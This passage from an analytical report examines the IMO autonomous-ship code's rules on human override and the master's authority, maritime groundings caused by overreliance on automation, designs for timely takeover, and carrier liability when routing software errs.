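That argument reads the text too broadly. A limit of deviation is how far a ship may stray from its planned route, and a ship that deliberately adopts a new track 40 miles away is following a different route. The captain must also verify that the plan is correct. On a 3,000-mile crossing, a corridor 100 miles wide covers 300,000 square nautical miles, about the area of Egypt. An officer with good charts could check all of it for shoals, but nobody can check the weather across it a week ahead. If approving such a corridor satisfied the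 rule, the ban on unapproved changes would restrict very little in mid-ocean.

Wide limits are easier to defend if they come with conditions the captain can check. For example, the captain might let the software take the ship up to 20 miles from the track until noon the next day, provided forecast waves stay below 5 metres and the ship's speed stays well away from the speed that causes heavy rolling. The captain would then be checking a small area and a short forecast. It is still unclear whether this counts as approving a modification, and a flag State could reasonably refuse to accept it. An owner who plans to work this way should get the flag State's agreement during the approval process.

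### Taking back control

Under paragraph 16.5, the override should be simple to operate, independent of the system it controls, and able to give a person control immediately. A "stop" button on the routing program's own screen would not be independent, because it might stop working if the program froze. A separate switch that disconnects the program from the engine and rudder would probably meet this requirement.

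Under paragraph 8.7 of IMO's rules, crew and remote operators should also be able to understand the system's outputs, verify its decisions where appropriate, and intervene. They should always be "able and prepared" to take over, and should have "ample time" and enough information to understand the situation first. Under paragraph 10.7, the software should let them check its behaviour at any time.

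IMO doesn't define "ample time" in minutes, but it clearly requires this separately from an immediate override. If the software calls an officer to the bridge 30 seconds before a collision, the officer hasn't had ample time, even if the override switch works perfectly. The designers therefore have to determine how long a person needs and make the software detect trouble at least that early.

One of the less developed parts of the Code is how people and automation work together. Saudi Arabia proposed provisions on it, and IMO postponed them to the trial period after adoption.

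Friedman (2026), in *A new International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships*, sees a contradiction between calling a function autonomous and requiring human oversight of it, and doubts that any function could be completely autonomous under the Code. She worked from an advanced draft, but the adopted text keeps both ideas. The contradiction is milder than it looks, because IMO defines "autonomous" as determining control actions without human intervention under specified conditions, and a person can be ready to intervene without taking part in each action. Her doubt is justified for software that acts with nobody on call, because the Code requires someone to be always able and prepared to take over.

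### One master, on board if anyone is

One human master is responsible for the ship at all times, whatever the software is doing. Several people may hold the post during a voyage, but only one at a time. The master may work from a remote operations centre ashore if no one is aboard the ship. If anyone is aboard, the master should be too.

For crewed ships, this prevents an owner from moving the captain to an office and leaving a smaller crew at sea. The ore carrier in the Polaris study of an unmanned bridge would still need its captain on board, even when the bridge was empty. IMO also requires that the captain receive alerts at all times, so the captain can't leave a problem to the officer on call and learn about it later.

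The Code is also relevant to HMM's plan to let staff in Busan adjust ships' speed. IMO requires that only one location control a ship at a time, and that both the ship and the centre ashore clearly show which of them has control. IMO doesn't give either location priority, but the responsible master would be on the ship, so the company's procedures should let the bridge take back control without asking.

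The Code mentions the captain's "overriding authority" only in a list of things the company should consider in its safety management system. That would be weak protection on its own, but the Code supplements SOLAS, whose rule against restricting the captain's safety decisions still applies.

### A record of at least 30 days

The ship's systems should store data for a set period of at least 30 days, in enough detail to reconstruct its operation, including automated decisions. For a routing program, a useful record would include the forecast it used, the limits in force, the routes it rejected and the captain's approval. IMO doesn't list these items, so a manufacturer might store the final route and little else. Under the Code, software should also be explainable in all its decision-making, which supports keeping the fuller record.

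Thirty days is a short time to keep records in ocean shipping. NAPA's Lila Global voyage took 34 days, so a ship that kept records only for the minimum period would have deleted the first four days before it arrived. Thirty days may be enough after an accident, because investigators can secure the data quickly, but a dispute about a detour may begin months later. IMO gives the flag State and accident investigators a right to the data on request, but gives none to the captain whose decision is in question. Owners would be wise to keep routing records much longer and let captains have copies.

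### Does the Code cover a speed optimiser on a crewed ship?

The Code applies to cargo ships covered by chapter I of SOLAS. The U.S. Coast Guard's *Adoption of the International Code* (2026) describes these as cargo ships of 500 gross tonnage or more. IMO invites governments to apply the Code to smaller ships as far as practicable. The Code excludes warships and high-speed cargo craft.

The Code can apply to a ship with a crew on board. DNV's *IMO MSC 111* (2026) notes that it covers individual autonomous or remote functions even when people on board perform the others. But IMO states in the preamble that enhanced automation alone doesn't make a ship autonomous. The ship must have autonomous or remote technology that augments or replaces functions its crew would otherwise perform.

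A device that holds the engine speed an officer has selected looks like enhanced automation. A program that selects the speed and moves the engine lever seems to meet IMO's definition of autonomous, because it determines a control action without human intervention. It also replaces something an officer used to do. On the definitions alone, systems such as HiNAS Control and Samsung's SAS could fall under the Code.

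The Code applies only when the flag State considers compliance with other rules "impracticable or insufficient". If a qualified officer is on the bridge and can take over, the ship can comply with the ordinary rules on watchkeeping and navigation, so the flag State has little reason to apply the Code. The case for applying it is stronger when the bridge is empty, because the ordinary rules are written for a crewed bridge. A speed optimiser on a normally crewed ship therefore probably falls outside the Code. A flag State could still decide that existing rules are insufficient for software that revises its own speed plan, so two countries might treat identical equipment differently.

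A speed plan sent from shore may also count as remote operation, which IMO defines as operating a ship's functions from outside the ship. If a revised plan changes the engine speed as soon as it arrives, the office that sent it is arguably operating the engine. Under the Code, the office would then need a certificate for each ship it controlled, and its staff would need qualifications at least equal to those of seafarers in the same role. An owner could largely avoid this argument by having an officer on board accept each plan before it takes effect.

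The Code treats each function separately, and a ship with automated decision support alone wouldn't fall under it. Some accounts describe its scope too broadly. Morgan (2026), in *IMO Adopts MASS Code*, writes that it covers four degrees of autonomy, starting with ships whose crews have automated decision support. IMO used those degrees in earlier work, but the adopted text doesn't contain them.

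Oddly, the captain of a ship with an empty bridge would have a technical lock on the voyage plan, while software on an ordinary container ship might change the speed with no such lock. An owner could still adopt the approval rule voluntarily, with a software setting and a page in the company's procedures.

### Where the rules on the captain came from

The rule that keeps the master on board closely follows a 2025 proposal. The Council of the EU's *Proposed Amendments to chapter 15 (Human Element) of the MASS Code* (2025) contains the draft submission to the IMO. Its sponsors were Germany, the Netherlands, Spain, the United Kingdom, the International Federation of Shipmasters' Associations, the transport unions' federation ITF, and the Nautical Institute, a professional body for seafarers.

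IMO had spent years on a single chapter about the "human element", and the sponsors thought this approach had left gaps and repetition. An IMO correspondence group had already agreed to move the provisions on human-centred design and human-machine interaction to the chapter on system design. The sponsors proposed limiting the rest of the human element chapter to manning and training. They also wanted the whole Code reviewed against IMO's checklist on the human element.

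Much of their text survived in the adopted chapter 14, on manning, training and watchkeeping. The wording is almost the same on the master's responsibility, on having one master at a time, and on keeping the master aboard with the crew. The chapter also keeps clear lines of authority between ship and shore. It omits a proposed crew list that would have included remote operators, and a provision against overburdening those operators with systems and screens.

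The sponsors also wanted to postpone deciding whether one master could command several ships at once. An earlier IMO group had supported the idea in principle. The adopted Code allows only one master per ship but doesn't prohibit a master from commanding several ships. This matters little while crews are on board, since a master can't be on two ships at once.

At IMO's May 2026 session, the Cook Islands expressed concern that the draft Code hadn't sufficiently considered the human element, and asked how seafarers, particularly those from developing countries, would move to other work.

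### From voluntary to mandatory

According to IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships* (2026), IMO plans to develop the mandatory code in 2028, adopt it by 1 July 2030 and bring it into force on 1 January 2032. Several delegations called this timetable unrealistic and suggested 2036 for entry into force. The working group accepted that 2032 was ambitious but kept 2030 as the target for adoption.

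Before then, governments and companies are supposed to report their experience with the voluntary version. The working group ran out of time in May to design this "experience-building phase", so the committee deferred the work to its next session. IMO's *112th session of the Maritime Safety Committee* (2026) sets that session for 14 to 18 December 2026, so there was no outcome as of early December. The group's draft instructions are to produce a framework, a reporting template and specifications for a shared data store.

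DNV points out that IMO can adopt the mandatory code before this phase is complete. The binding rules could therefore be based on little evidence from few ships. If flag States leave speed optimisers outside the Code, that evidence may not cover the most common kind of automatic control. IMO could also ask ships that use speed optimisers for voluntary reports, including how many changes the software proposed, how many the captain refused and how often an officer had to override it.

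## Can the officer on watch notice a bad decision and take over in time?

An officer can usually switch off an automatic system in seconds but may take far longer to realise that it needs switching off. In 1995 the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* missed a growing position error for about 33 hours. In 2024 the crew of the survey ship HMNZS *Manawanui* spent almost 13 minutes trying to control a ship that was still on autopilot. In both cases the override worked once somebody used it, but by then it was too late to prevent the grounding.

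### The steps of an override

To override a system, an officer has to notice that something is wrong, understand what the system is doing, decide to intervene, take control, and confirm that the system is no longer in control.

| Step | Ship on a collision course | Ship on a poor ocean route |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | Another vessel gets closer on radar or through the window | A line on a screen moves, while the sea stays calm |
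| Understand | Work out whether the system has detected the vessel and plans to turn | Find out which forecast and limits produced the new route |
| Decide | Take over now or give the system another minute | Question a route that people ashore may prefer |
| Act | Disengage the system and turn | Restore the old route or ask the captain to approve another |
| Confirm | Watch the rudder and heading respond | Check that track control and the engine have dropped the new plan |

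The officer may not notice a problem because an alarm is off or because every screen shows the same wrong figure. A new speed is harder to understand when the display doesn't give the reason for it. The officer may put off deciding whether to take over because the system has always worked before.

Some officers intervene too gently. A hard turn by the cargo ship *Polesie* in the final minutes could still have prevented its fatal collision with another cargo ship, *Verity*. gCaptain's *Fatal German Bight Ship Collision Was Wholly Avoidable, MAIB Says* reports that *Polesie*'s officer kept making small autopilot adjustments instead of taking manual control.

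Steering and speed may have separate controls. An officer who takes the helm to avoid a fishing boat may therefore leave the speed automation engaged, and the engine could then speed up during the turn.

Two ships meeting head-on, each at 15 knots, close at 30 knots, so an officer who notices the danger at four miles has eight minutes before the ships meet. If the officer takes two minutes to work out what the system is going to do, one to decide and half a minute to take control, four and a half minutes remain for the turn to take effect. Noticing at two miles would leave only 30 seconds.

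Knowing the system's settings saves some of this time. ABB's *Navigating the future* (2022) gives example settings under which the company's collision-avoidance software looks 30 minutes ahead and considers a manoeuvre if it predicts a risky encounter within 15. If another ship is only 12 minutes away and the software hasn't proposed a turn, it has either rated the risk acceptable or failed to detect the ship. An officer who doesn't know the settings may keep waiting for a proposal.

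A poor ocean route gives the officer hours for every step but much less reason to begin. Suppose a new route will take a ship within 50 miles of a storm's centre in 36 hours, and the captain would want to stay 200 miles away. The ship has to move 150 miles to one side, which takes nearly 11 hours at 14 knots even if it turns directly away from its track. It must therefore turn within about 25 hours of the route change, or within 21 hours if swell slows it to 10 knots. A later override will still work, but it can't keep the ship 200 miles from the storm. By then the watch will have changed several times, and the officer on duty may never have seen the original route change.

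### *Royal Majesty*: 17 miles off the track

*Royal Majesty* left Bermuda for Boston at about noon on 9 June 1995 and ran aground near Nantucket Island the following night with 1,509 people on board. Nobody was hurt, but the damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million. The NTSB's *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997) traces the accident to a loose antenna cable.

About an hour after departure, the cable connection separated and the GPS receiver lost its satellite signals. The receiver switched to dead reckoning, which estimates a position from the last known one using the ship's heading and speed. This estimate didn't allow for the wind and current pushing the ship sideways. The ship drifted west-southwest at about half a knot, and after 33 hours it was 17 miles from where its officers thought it was.

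The receiver chirped for one second and displayed the abbreviations "SOL" and "DR" in small type. It was in the chart room behind the main console, and the installer hadn't connected its external alarm. The officers knew what the abbreviations meant but testified that they hadn't seen them.

The receiver also marked its data as invalid, but the autopilot's manufacturer hadn't programmed it to read that mark. The autopilot's designers had expected a receiver without satellite signals to send blank data, stop transmitting or repeat the same position. The autopilot therefore treated the estimates as satellite positions and steered by them.

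A separate alarm was meant to sound if the GPS position differed by more than 200 metres from the autopilot's own estimate. But both estimates now used the same compass and speed data, so they agreed while the ship drifted away from both positions. The crew had come to rely on this alarm because it had sounded during earlier GPS faults.

The officers plotted the ship's position on a paper chart every hour, but they took the coordinates from the same GPS receiver. A second radio navigation system, Loran-C, showed the correct position at the grounding site, and the NTSB found no evidence that it had failed earlier. The chief officer said he had compared the two systems and found their positions about a mile apart, but the board concluded that the crew hadn't cross-checked them properly.

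On the evening of 10 June, the chief officer saw a radar target where he expected the buoy marking the entrance to the Boston traffic lanes. Glare from the setting sun prevented him from identifying it by eye. The target was probably a different buoy marking a wreck about 17 miles west of the lanes. He told the captain that the ship had passed the entrance buoy, and didn't mention his uncertainty to the second officer, who took over at 20:00.

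Lookouts then reported a yellow light and several high red lights, which were on Nantucket. The second officer acknowledged the reports but did nothing. He never saw the next buoy in the lanes, but told the captain that he had, because the GPS showed the ship on its track.

The captain phoned the bridge three times and visited it three times between 16:45 and 22:00, but each time he relied on his officers' word or on displays and charts that used the false position. Shortly after his last visit, a lookout reported blue and white water ahead. At about 22:20 the ship veered unexpectedly, and the second officer immediately switched to manual steering. The captain ran to the bridge, set a radar to a longer range and saw Nantucket less than 10 miles away. He ordered a hard turn to the right, but the ship grounded before the helmsman could respond.

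The depth alarm could have warned the officers up to 40 minutes earlier. They normally set it to sound with 3 metres of water under the keel, but it was still at zero, the setting they used in port.

The NTSB blamed the officers' overreliance on the automation, the second officer's failure to act on the warning signs, the training the owner provided, and the equipment's design. The lookouts had noticed most of the signs. The second officer needed to recognize that several small oddities had one explanation, but a convincing map in front of him made each one easier to dismiss.

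### HMNZS *Manawanui*: the autopilot that looked like a broken thruster

On 5 October 2024 the New Zealand naval ship *Manawanui* was surveying the sea near a reef off Samoa, with 75 people on board. It was moving at about 6 knots towards the reef, roughly half a mile away, and was due to turn right. The ship had azimuth thrusters, propeller units that rotate to steer it. New Zealand Defence Force's *Court of Inquiry HMNZS Manawanui* reconstructs what happened from the voyage recorder:

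| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 18:13:08 | The ship appears to go into autopilot, heading towards the reef |
| 18:14:47 | The officer of the watch tries to turn right, but the thrusters don't follow |
| 18:15:20 | An ECDIS alarm starts sounding |
| 18:15:57 | The officer reports that he can't steer to starboard |
| 18:16:43 | He orders the thrusters astern at 80% power, but they keep pushing ahead |
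| 18:17:20 | The captain reaches the bridge |
| 18:17:59 | The ship hits the reef at about 10.7 knots |
| 18:27:40 | The crew disengage the autopilot and regain full control |

The officer reported the steering problem 70 seconds after he first tried to turn. Two minutes remained before the ship ran aground, but he and the officer supervising him wrongly believed that the thruster controls had failed, according to the New Zealand Defence Force's *Details from interim Court of Inquiry report into HMNZS Manawanui incident released* (2024).

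The controls apparently still changed the thrusters' power but not their direction, so when the officer ordered full power astern, the ship accelerated towards the reef. A minute before the attempted turn, he and his supervisor had been discussing drills for machinery breakdowns, which may have made a breakdown seem the obvious explanation.

The correct first response to a thruster failure was to take the ship out of autopilot, so the crew could have regained control even after misdiagnosing the fault. They didn't take that step until almost ten minutes after the grounding, when somebody on the bridge suggested it. Attempts to move the ship off the reef failed, and everyone got off safely before it sank the next day.

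The New Zealand Defence Force's *Final Court of Inquiry into HMNZS Manawanui grounding and sinking in Samoa* (2025) lists 12 contributing factors in addition to the direct causes. Training was among the most important. Neither the captain nor the supervising officer held the required endorsement for the ship. The officer of the watch held one, but the court found he wasn't eligible for it because he hadn't completed the necessary courses. The crew also hadn't loaded a navigation plan for the survey into the electronic chart system.

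Having more people on the bridge didn't produce a better diagnosis. The captain arrived with 39 seconds left and heard that the engines were at full astern. The officer had ordered that, but the thrusters weren't doing it. A captain called at the last moment will usually start from the officer's explanation.

### Why officers silence alarms

The ECDIS alarm on *Manawanui* sounded for more than two and a half minutes before the grounding, and the recorder picked up no comment about it. Crews hear many alarms that need no action. The British and Danish accident investigators, MAIB and DMAIB, studied this after finding a mismatch between how officers used ECDIS and how its designers intended them to use it. According to the Department for Transport's *MAIB and DMAIB Report* (2021), the mismatch had appeared in investigations of groundings since 2008.

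MAIB's *Collaborative study on the application and usability of ECDIS published* says researchers interviewed 155 users and observed voyages on 31 ships in European waters between February and July 2018. These methods are better for explaining officers' habits than for measuring how common those habits are.

Officers valued ECDIS most for showing the ship's position in real time and most often complained about the number of alerts. DMAIB's *ECDIS application and usability* reports that some officers coped by disabling or silencing the alarms, while others routinely accepted them without investigating. Both habits reduced distraction but left officers without the warnings the alarms were meant to give.

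Officers may have good reason to treat many alarms as a nuisance in a narrow channel, where a pilot is on board and everyone is looking outside. But the accidents often happened in coastal or open water, where alarms were rarer and a lone officer paid less attention to navigation. Alarms are most useful there, but an officer who has learned to silence them elsewhere is also most likely to miss something there.

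The study also cites a 2019 survey by the insurer Shipowners' Club, in which 45% of respondents agreed that crews silenced alarms without investigating because of alarm fatigue. Among third officers, usually the most junior on watch, 60% agreed, compared with 44% of captains.

Officers have good reason to trust satellite positions, which are usually right. Manual checks seldom find an error, so some officers considered them counterproductive, according to DMAIB. Only those who had experienced inaccurate charts or unannounced satellite disruption fully appreciated the checks. A radar overlay takes less effort because it draws the radar picture on top of the chart, so officers can see a displaced coastline at a glance. It can't check a position in mid-ocean, where there is no coastline to compare.

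Good routing software could encourage the same confidence. If it makes four route changes a day and one in 200 is bad, an officer would typically see a bad one about every 50 days.

### People are poor monitors, but they also get tired

In its annual report, published in July 2025, MAIB called for a radical rethink of the human watchkeeper's role. It wrote that "humans do not make good monitors" and that people with too little to do will find other things to occupy them (MAIB, 2025; reproduced in IIMS's *UK MAIB Annual Report 2024 published*). Nautilus Federation's *MAIB urges rethink on watchkeeping in 'the digital age' as collisions persist* (2025) reports that MAIB also plans to examine why officers are reluctant to use functions that would alert them to danger.

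MAIB investigates accidents, so it sees few of the watches on which an officer caught a mistake, but its judgement fits the earlier research that NTSB cited on people supervising automated systems. People do this kind of work badly, which is a serious problem for software that "acts unless stopped", because its safeguard is a person supervising it.

But removing the software wouldn't make that person alert. In March 2025 the container ship *Solong* hit the anchored tanker *Stena Immaculate* in the North Sea at 16 knots. gCaptain's *Solong and Stena Immaculate Interim Report* says the captain had been keeping watch alone since 07:00, almost three hours before the collision, in visibility that varied between a quarter of a mile and two miles. At 16 knots a ship covers two miles in seven and a half minutes and a quarter of a mile in less than one. A system that detected the tanker and raised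 an alarm earlier might have helped, if someone had switched it on. Maritime Journal's *Fatigue, collisions and understaffed crews* reports that MAIB blames serious accidents on fatigue, poor watchkeeping and the underuse of navigation technology.

Kalevi Tervo of ABB, a ship automation vendor, argues that an electronic lookout is most useful in quiet conditions, such as good weather on the open sea. In MarineLink's *Tech Talk* (2026) he calls this the "automation sweet spot", because the equipment works within its limits while the crew can rest. The argument is strong for spotting ships, because boredom doesn't affect a camera. It is weaker for an officer who must stay on the bridge and supervise, because automation gives that officer even less to do during the dullest hours. A rested officer whom the system alerts early may perform better than a bored one who has watched it for three hours.

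Douglas Owen, a human-factors consultant quoted in the same article, says a human lookout knows the plan and may step in when something distracts the officer. The lookouts on *Royal Majesty* did part of this by reporting what they saw, but they had no display that showed the second officer was wrong.

Automation can also help crews learn. Torsten Pedersen, who oversaw the installation of Orca AI's system on 100 Seaspan ships, says managers used its data to give captains feedback on arrivals and departures. The Maritime Executive's *AI Navigation's Advocates Put a Premium on Human Skill* reports that the company saw immediate safety improvements but gives no figures. Closer attention by managers may explain part of the improvement, as it may with Orca AI's own figures.

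### What a good takeover trial would measure

Robosys Automation, which makes autonomous navigation software, has run trials on bridge simulators with Australian Maritime College. MarineLink reports that participants tried to tell the software's courses from those set by people. The software's choices fell in the middle of the range, while some people chose more extreme courses. The article doesn't give the number of participants or how accurate they were.

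Such a trial may make officers trust the software more, but it tests whether a course looks human, not whether it is safe. A more useful experiment would show officers a mixture of good routes and routes with planted errors, such as an old storm position. If they accepted 95% of the good routes and 90% of the bad ones, they would be trusting the software without checking it very well. Researchers could then show half the officers the reasons for each route. The explanations would be helping if those officers accepted far fewer bad routes and almost as many good ones. If they accepted more of both, the explanations would be increasing their trust without helping them spot errors.

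Equipment tests don't measure this either. The manufacturer Anschütz validated its collision-avoidance system in more than 250 scenarios and said all its functions performed excellently. Those results cover what happens when the system works, so they don't show whether an officer would notice a failure and take over in time.

No published trial appears to have measured how long officers on working ships take to notice and stop a bad change by a speed optimiser. Polaris plans to use crew response times in its study of an unmanned bridge, and these could be a useful starting point. A trial would need to consider the slowest times as well as the average, because a collision is most likely with the slowest officers. If testers chose 59 officers at random and all of them took over within six minutes, they could be 95% confident that at least 95% of officers would do the same in the same conditions.

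Those conditions would have to include an unannounced fault at 03:00 after two quiet hours, because people who enter a simulator expecting an emergency will probably notice it sooner than they would at sea. Testers should also stop timing only when the ship responds to the officer. On *Manawanui*, the officer moved the controls almost 13 minutes before he had full control.

A shore centre needs an additional test, because its operator may be helping another ship. Suppose an operator supervises ten ships, and each needs 20 minutes of help once a day at a random time. While the operator helps one, there is about a 12% chance that another will call. The risk is higher in bad weather, when several ships may need help at once. The "ample time" that IMO requires for taking over would have to include this wait.

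### Losing skills, or never learning them

The two groundings are better evidence of poor training than of lost skill, although Dennis Bryant plausibly argues in a MarineLink column that increasing automation is causing some mariners to lose basic skills. The second officer on *Royal Majesty* had three weeks of on-the-job training, mostly in routine conditions, so he had probably seen few malfunctions. The NTSB cites a study of 100 marine accidents in which inadequate knowledge of equipment contributed to 35%, and poor design to about a third.

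Routing software could still wear down officers' skills by leaving them less routine practice. The officers on *HMM Emerald* take over only in heavier traffic, so they still handle the difficult encounters but get less practice with the easy ones. A junior officer may have to avoid five ships after rarely having avoided even one by hand. Officers could also stop learning how their ship behaves in different waves if the program usually chooses the speed for them.

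Familiarity with the equipment fades too. A cruise ship officer told the ECDIS researchers that he or she needed about a week back on board to get used to the system again. Officers rarely opened the manuals and usually asked a colleague instead, which won't help a lone officer at night. Every week, a captain could have each officer plan a day's speeds and avoid some ships by hand in light traffic. This would use a little more fuel, and the officers could compare their choices with the program's afterwards.

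### Designs that give the officer a better chance

An approval window gives a person a fixed time to accept a change, and the ship keeps to its existing plan if nobody answers. This suits ocean routes, where an hour's delay usually does little harm. HiNAS Control instead gives a three-minute warning before a turn and goes ahead if nobody responds. That may be better for collision avoidance, since doing nothing could be fatal. For a route near a storm, the display should also show the latest time at which the ship can still get clear. In the earlier example, the officer would then know that they had to decide within about 25 hours, and the program could call the captain well before that.

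Showing reasons helps the officer understand a decision only if the officer can check them. "Optimised for weather" gives nothing to check. "The 06:00 forecast moves the storm 60 miles north, and the new track keeps waves below 6 metres" gives a time, a distance and a limit that the officer can compare with another source. Even then, a clear explanation can make a mistake more convincing, as the map did on *Royal Majesty*. The display should therefore show the result of an independent check beside the reasons.

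Alerts based on the track's total distance from the plan the captain approved catch changes that are individually small. Suppose the software moves a track 8 miles south every six hours and alerts the officer only when a single change exceeds 10 miles. After four days it has moved the track 128 miles without an alert. Measuring from the approved plan would trigger the alert at the second change. The autopilot on *Royal Majesty* had a related weakness, because it restarted its own estimate from each position it accepted and so could miss a slow error indefinitely.

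After that accident, the NTSB recommended comparing independent position receivers and making critical alarms continue until somebody silences them. The second recommendation is difficult because, as the ECDIS study shows, officers already silence too many alarms. Manufacturers should reserve continuous alarms for a few faults, such as losing the satellite position or ignoring an officer's command. On *Manawanui*, the message "Autopilot engaged: steering order ignored" beside the thruster controls would have addressed the exact misunderstanding. The autopilot could instead disengage whenever someone moved the controls firmly, but an accidental knock might then leave a ship without steering control in a narrow channel.

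Alarms also need testing on the ship. *Royal Majesty*'s depth alarm was set to zero. IIMS's *Dangers of lone watchkeeping and fatigue highlighted after loss of prawn trawler* (2026) reports that the watch alarm on the fishing vessel *Crystal Stream* was neither working nor connected to the autopilot when the vessel hit an obstruction in 2025. Before sailing, officers could trigger the important alarms and check that someone on the bridge hears them. Disconnecting the GPS antenna for a minute in port would have shown how little warning *Royal Majesty*'s equipment gave.

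Drills make the other designs more useful. In DeepSea Technologies' *Why autonomy isn't the only path*, an engineer at a shipping company says crews must know an automated system's limitations and how to intervene. Drills should begin with an action that is safe for several possible causes of the problem. For example, if the ship doesn't respond, the officer should take it out of automatic control, check that the rudder or thrusters follow manual commands, and only then look for a fault.

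Drills for ocean routes should require the officer to notice the bad route, because an officer who is told to press the override button practises only the easiest part of taking over. The office could occasionally send a clearly unsafe route to a training display not connected to the engine or rudder. The captain would record how long the officer took to notice it, identify the problem and restore the approved plan. If several officers missed the same error, the company should change the display as well as the training.

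## Who answers for a loss when the software's route was wrong?

When a routing program takes a ship into dangerous seas, the shipowner will usually have to pay first and may recover little from the company that wrote the program. The captain rarely pays, but is the person most exposed to arrest and prosecution. According to Hill Dickinson's *IMO adopts international safety code for autonomous shipping* (2026), the MASS Code doesn't address liability, so these questions are left to other law.

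Suppose a container ship of 140,000 gross tonnage is crossing the Pacific on time charter. The owner has licensed a program that controls the ship's track and speed, and the charterer has told the captain to use it. The captain approved the program's plan before sailing and left automatic changes switched on. On the sixth night a new forecast arrives, and the program moves the track 30 miles north and slows the ship from 18 knots to 12 to save fuel, without requesting approval. The officer of the watch notices the change but does not intervene.

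The new track leads into 6-metre head seas with a 14-second period. At 12 knots, the ship meets a wave about every 11 seconds, which is half the 22 seconds it takes to complete a roll. This timing causes parametric rolling. A hundred containers holding $5 million of cargo go overboard, and a seaman is badly injured. The program has a limit on wave height but none on wave timing.

### Cargo owners against the carrier

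The cargo owners will claim against the carrier, the company that contracted to carry their goods. Assume that this is the shipowner. Their contracts will probably be subject to the Hague-Visby Rules, the 1968 revision of a 1924 treaty on sea cargo. Two of these rules matter most here:

- Before and at the beginning of the voyage, the carrier must exercise due diligence, or proper care, to make the ship seaworthy.
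- The carrier isn't liable for neglect by the master, crew, pilot or its other servants in navigating or managing the ship.

The second rule is the navigation defence, also called the nautical fault exception. It lets a carrier avoid paying for cargo that its own officers lost through bad navigation.

The leading case on how the two rules fit together is the UK Supreme Court's *Alize 1954 and another (Appellants) v Allianz Elementar Versicherungs AG and others* (2021), usually called *The CMA CGM Libra*. In May 2011 the container ship left the buoyed fairway outside Xiamen, China, and grounded on a shoal. The officers' voyage plan had left out a warning that the water outside the fairway was shallower than the chart showed. The shipowners asked the cargo owners to contribute to the cost of saving the ship, under a rule called general average. Most paid, but a few refused, arguing that the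 defective plan had made the ship unseaworthy, and they won in all three courts.

The owners argued that planning a voyage is navigation, so the defence covered any mistake in it. The Supreme Court held that bad navigation can make a ship unseaworthy, and that the defence doesn't apply if the carrier caused the loss by failing to exercise due diligence to make the ship seaworthy. It confirmed the usual test, which is whether a prudent owner who knew of the defect would have corrected it before sending the ship to sea.

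The owners also argued that they had met their duty by providing a competent crew and everything needed for safe navigation. The court disagreed, because the work itself must be done with proper care, whoever does it. The owners, as the carrier, were therefore liable for their officers' careless planning even if their planning system was sound.

A carrier can't escape liability for a loss simply because software produced the route plan. If the plan was dangerous when the ship sailed, the ship was probably unseaworthy.

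### Is a software error a navigation error?

In the example, the program changed the route on the sixth night, long after the duty to make the ship seaworthy had ended. But the program already lacked a rolling limit when the ship sailed. A prudent owner who knew this would have added the limit or switched off automatic changes. The Supreme Court accepted that a defect may not matter if the crew would reasonably be expected to fix it before any danger arose. On that basis, the owner could reply that an officer was there to stop a bad change. That reply is weak if the display showed the lower speed but nothing about rolling.

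The owner would next argue that it took proper care. Baird Maritime's *AI and automated ships pose new challenges in casualty liability* reports that Sir Nigel Teare, who tried the *Libra* case, discussed this argument in an address to insurance adjusters. He agreed with another judge, Sir Richard Aikens, that an owner isn't responsible for a defect that arose before the software came into the owner's control, or "orbit". The owner would be liable only if it should have found the defect afterwards by monitoring the software carefully, and Teare suspected that this negligence would be hard to prove.

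This may be too generous to owners. Under the Hague-Visby Rules, once cargo owners show that unseaworthiness caused the loss, the carrier has to prove it took proper care. An owner who had never tested the program would struggle to do so. Running it through a few past storms with the ship's real roll period would probably have revealed the missing limit.

The "orbit" argument also works better for a finished product than for a service. A routing company writes a new plan for each voyage while the ship is already in the owner's hands, much like a contractor carrying out repairs, and carriers are liable for careless contractors. In *The Muncaster Castle* (1961), the House of Lords held a carrier liable for cargo that seawater had damaged because a fitter at a reputable repair yard hadn't secured some covers properly.

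If the ship was seaworthy, the carrier would turn to the navigation defence. The defence lists the people whose errors it covers, and a program isn't a master, a pilot or anyone's servant. The Maritime Executive's *Will Owners of Autonomous Ships be Liable for Autonomous Mistakes?* (2023) reports Teare's warning that the answer may be less clear when software, rather than the second mate, makes a mistake in the plan. He suggested distinguishing a defect in the software, which would make the ship unseaworthy, from an error by the computer's artificial intelligence, which a court might treat like an error by the officer of the watch.

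That distinction is hard to apply. An ordinary routing program given the same forecast and settings will normally produce the same route, so whatever made it slow the ship to 12 knots was in the program when the ship sailed. That would make almost every software error a defect that existed at departure, yet a competent officer's mistakes don't make a ship unseaworthy. The prudent-owner test is a better way to draw the line, because a prudent owner might accept a program that makes one poor choice in 10,000 but not one that ignores rolling altogether.

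No court appears to have decided the point. Carey (2026), in *Carriage of Goods and Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships*, lists both the navigation defence and the treatment of software errors among the matters that remain uncertain. These are the likely results under the Hague-Visby Rules:

| Cause of the loss | Carrier's likely position |
|---|---|
| The plan was already dangerous when the ship sailed | Liable, unless everyone who worked on the plan took proper care |
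| The program had no rolling limit | Liable, unless proper checks would have missed this |
| The program was sound, but the forecast on the sixth day was badly wrong | Probably not liable |
| The program was sound, but the officer ignored a rolling alarm | Not liable, because of the navigation defence |

A carrier has a stronger defence against cargo owners' claims if its officer was careless than if its software was defective, so it has a reason to blame the officer.

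However, *One last case for the nautical fault exception?*, an article in Lloyd's Shipping & Trade Law, argues that courts have widened seaworthiness so far that the defence now covers little more than professional errors by competent seafarers. Two later treaties would favour cargo owners more. The Hamburg Rules presume that the carrier was at fault, and the Rotterdam Rules extend the duty of seaworthiness to the whole voyage, so that duty would cover the change on the sixth night. But as Carey notes, neither has replaced the older rules.

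For now, Carey recommends handling the uncertainty with clauses in bills of lading, the documents that record what the carrier received. A clause might treat the program's mistakes as the officer's. However, the Hague-Visby Rules void any term that reduces the carrier's liability below their minimum, so a court might refuse to apply such a clause.

### How much the carrier has to pay

The Hague-Visby Rules limit compensation to 666.67 SDR per package or 2 SDR per kilogram, whichever is higher. The SDR, a unit of account based on several currencies, is worth roughly $1.40. If each lost container held 10 tonnes of goods and the bill of lading didn't list the packages inside, the limit would be about $28,000 per container. The cargo owners would recover at most $2.8 million of their $5 million. If the bill listed 500 cartons in each container, the limit would exceed $450,000 per container, and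 they could recover everything.

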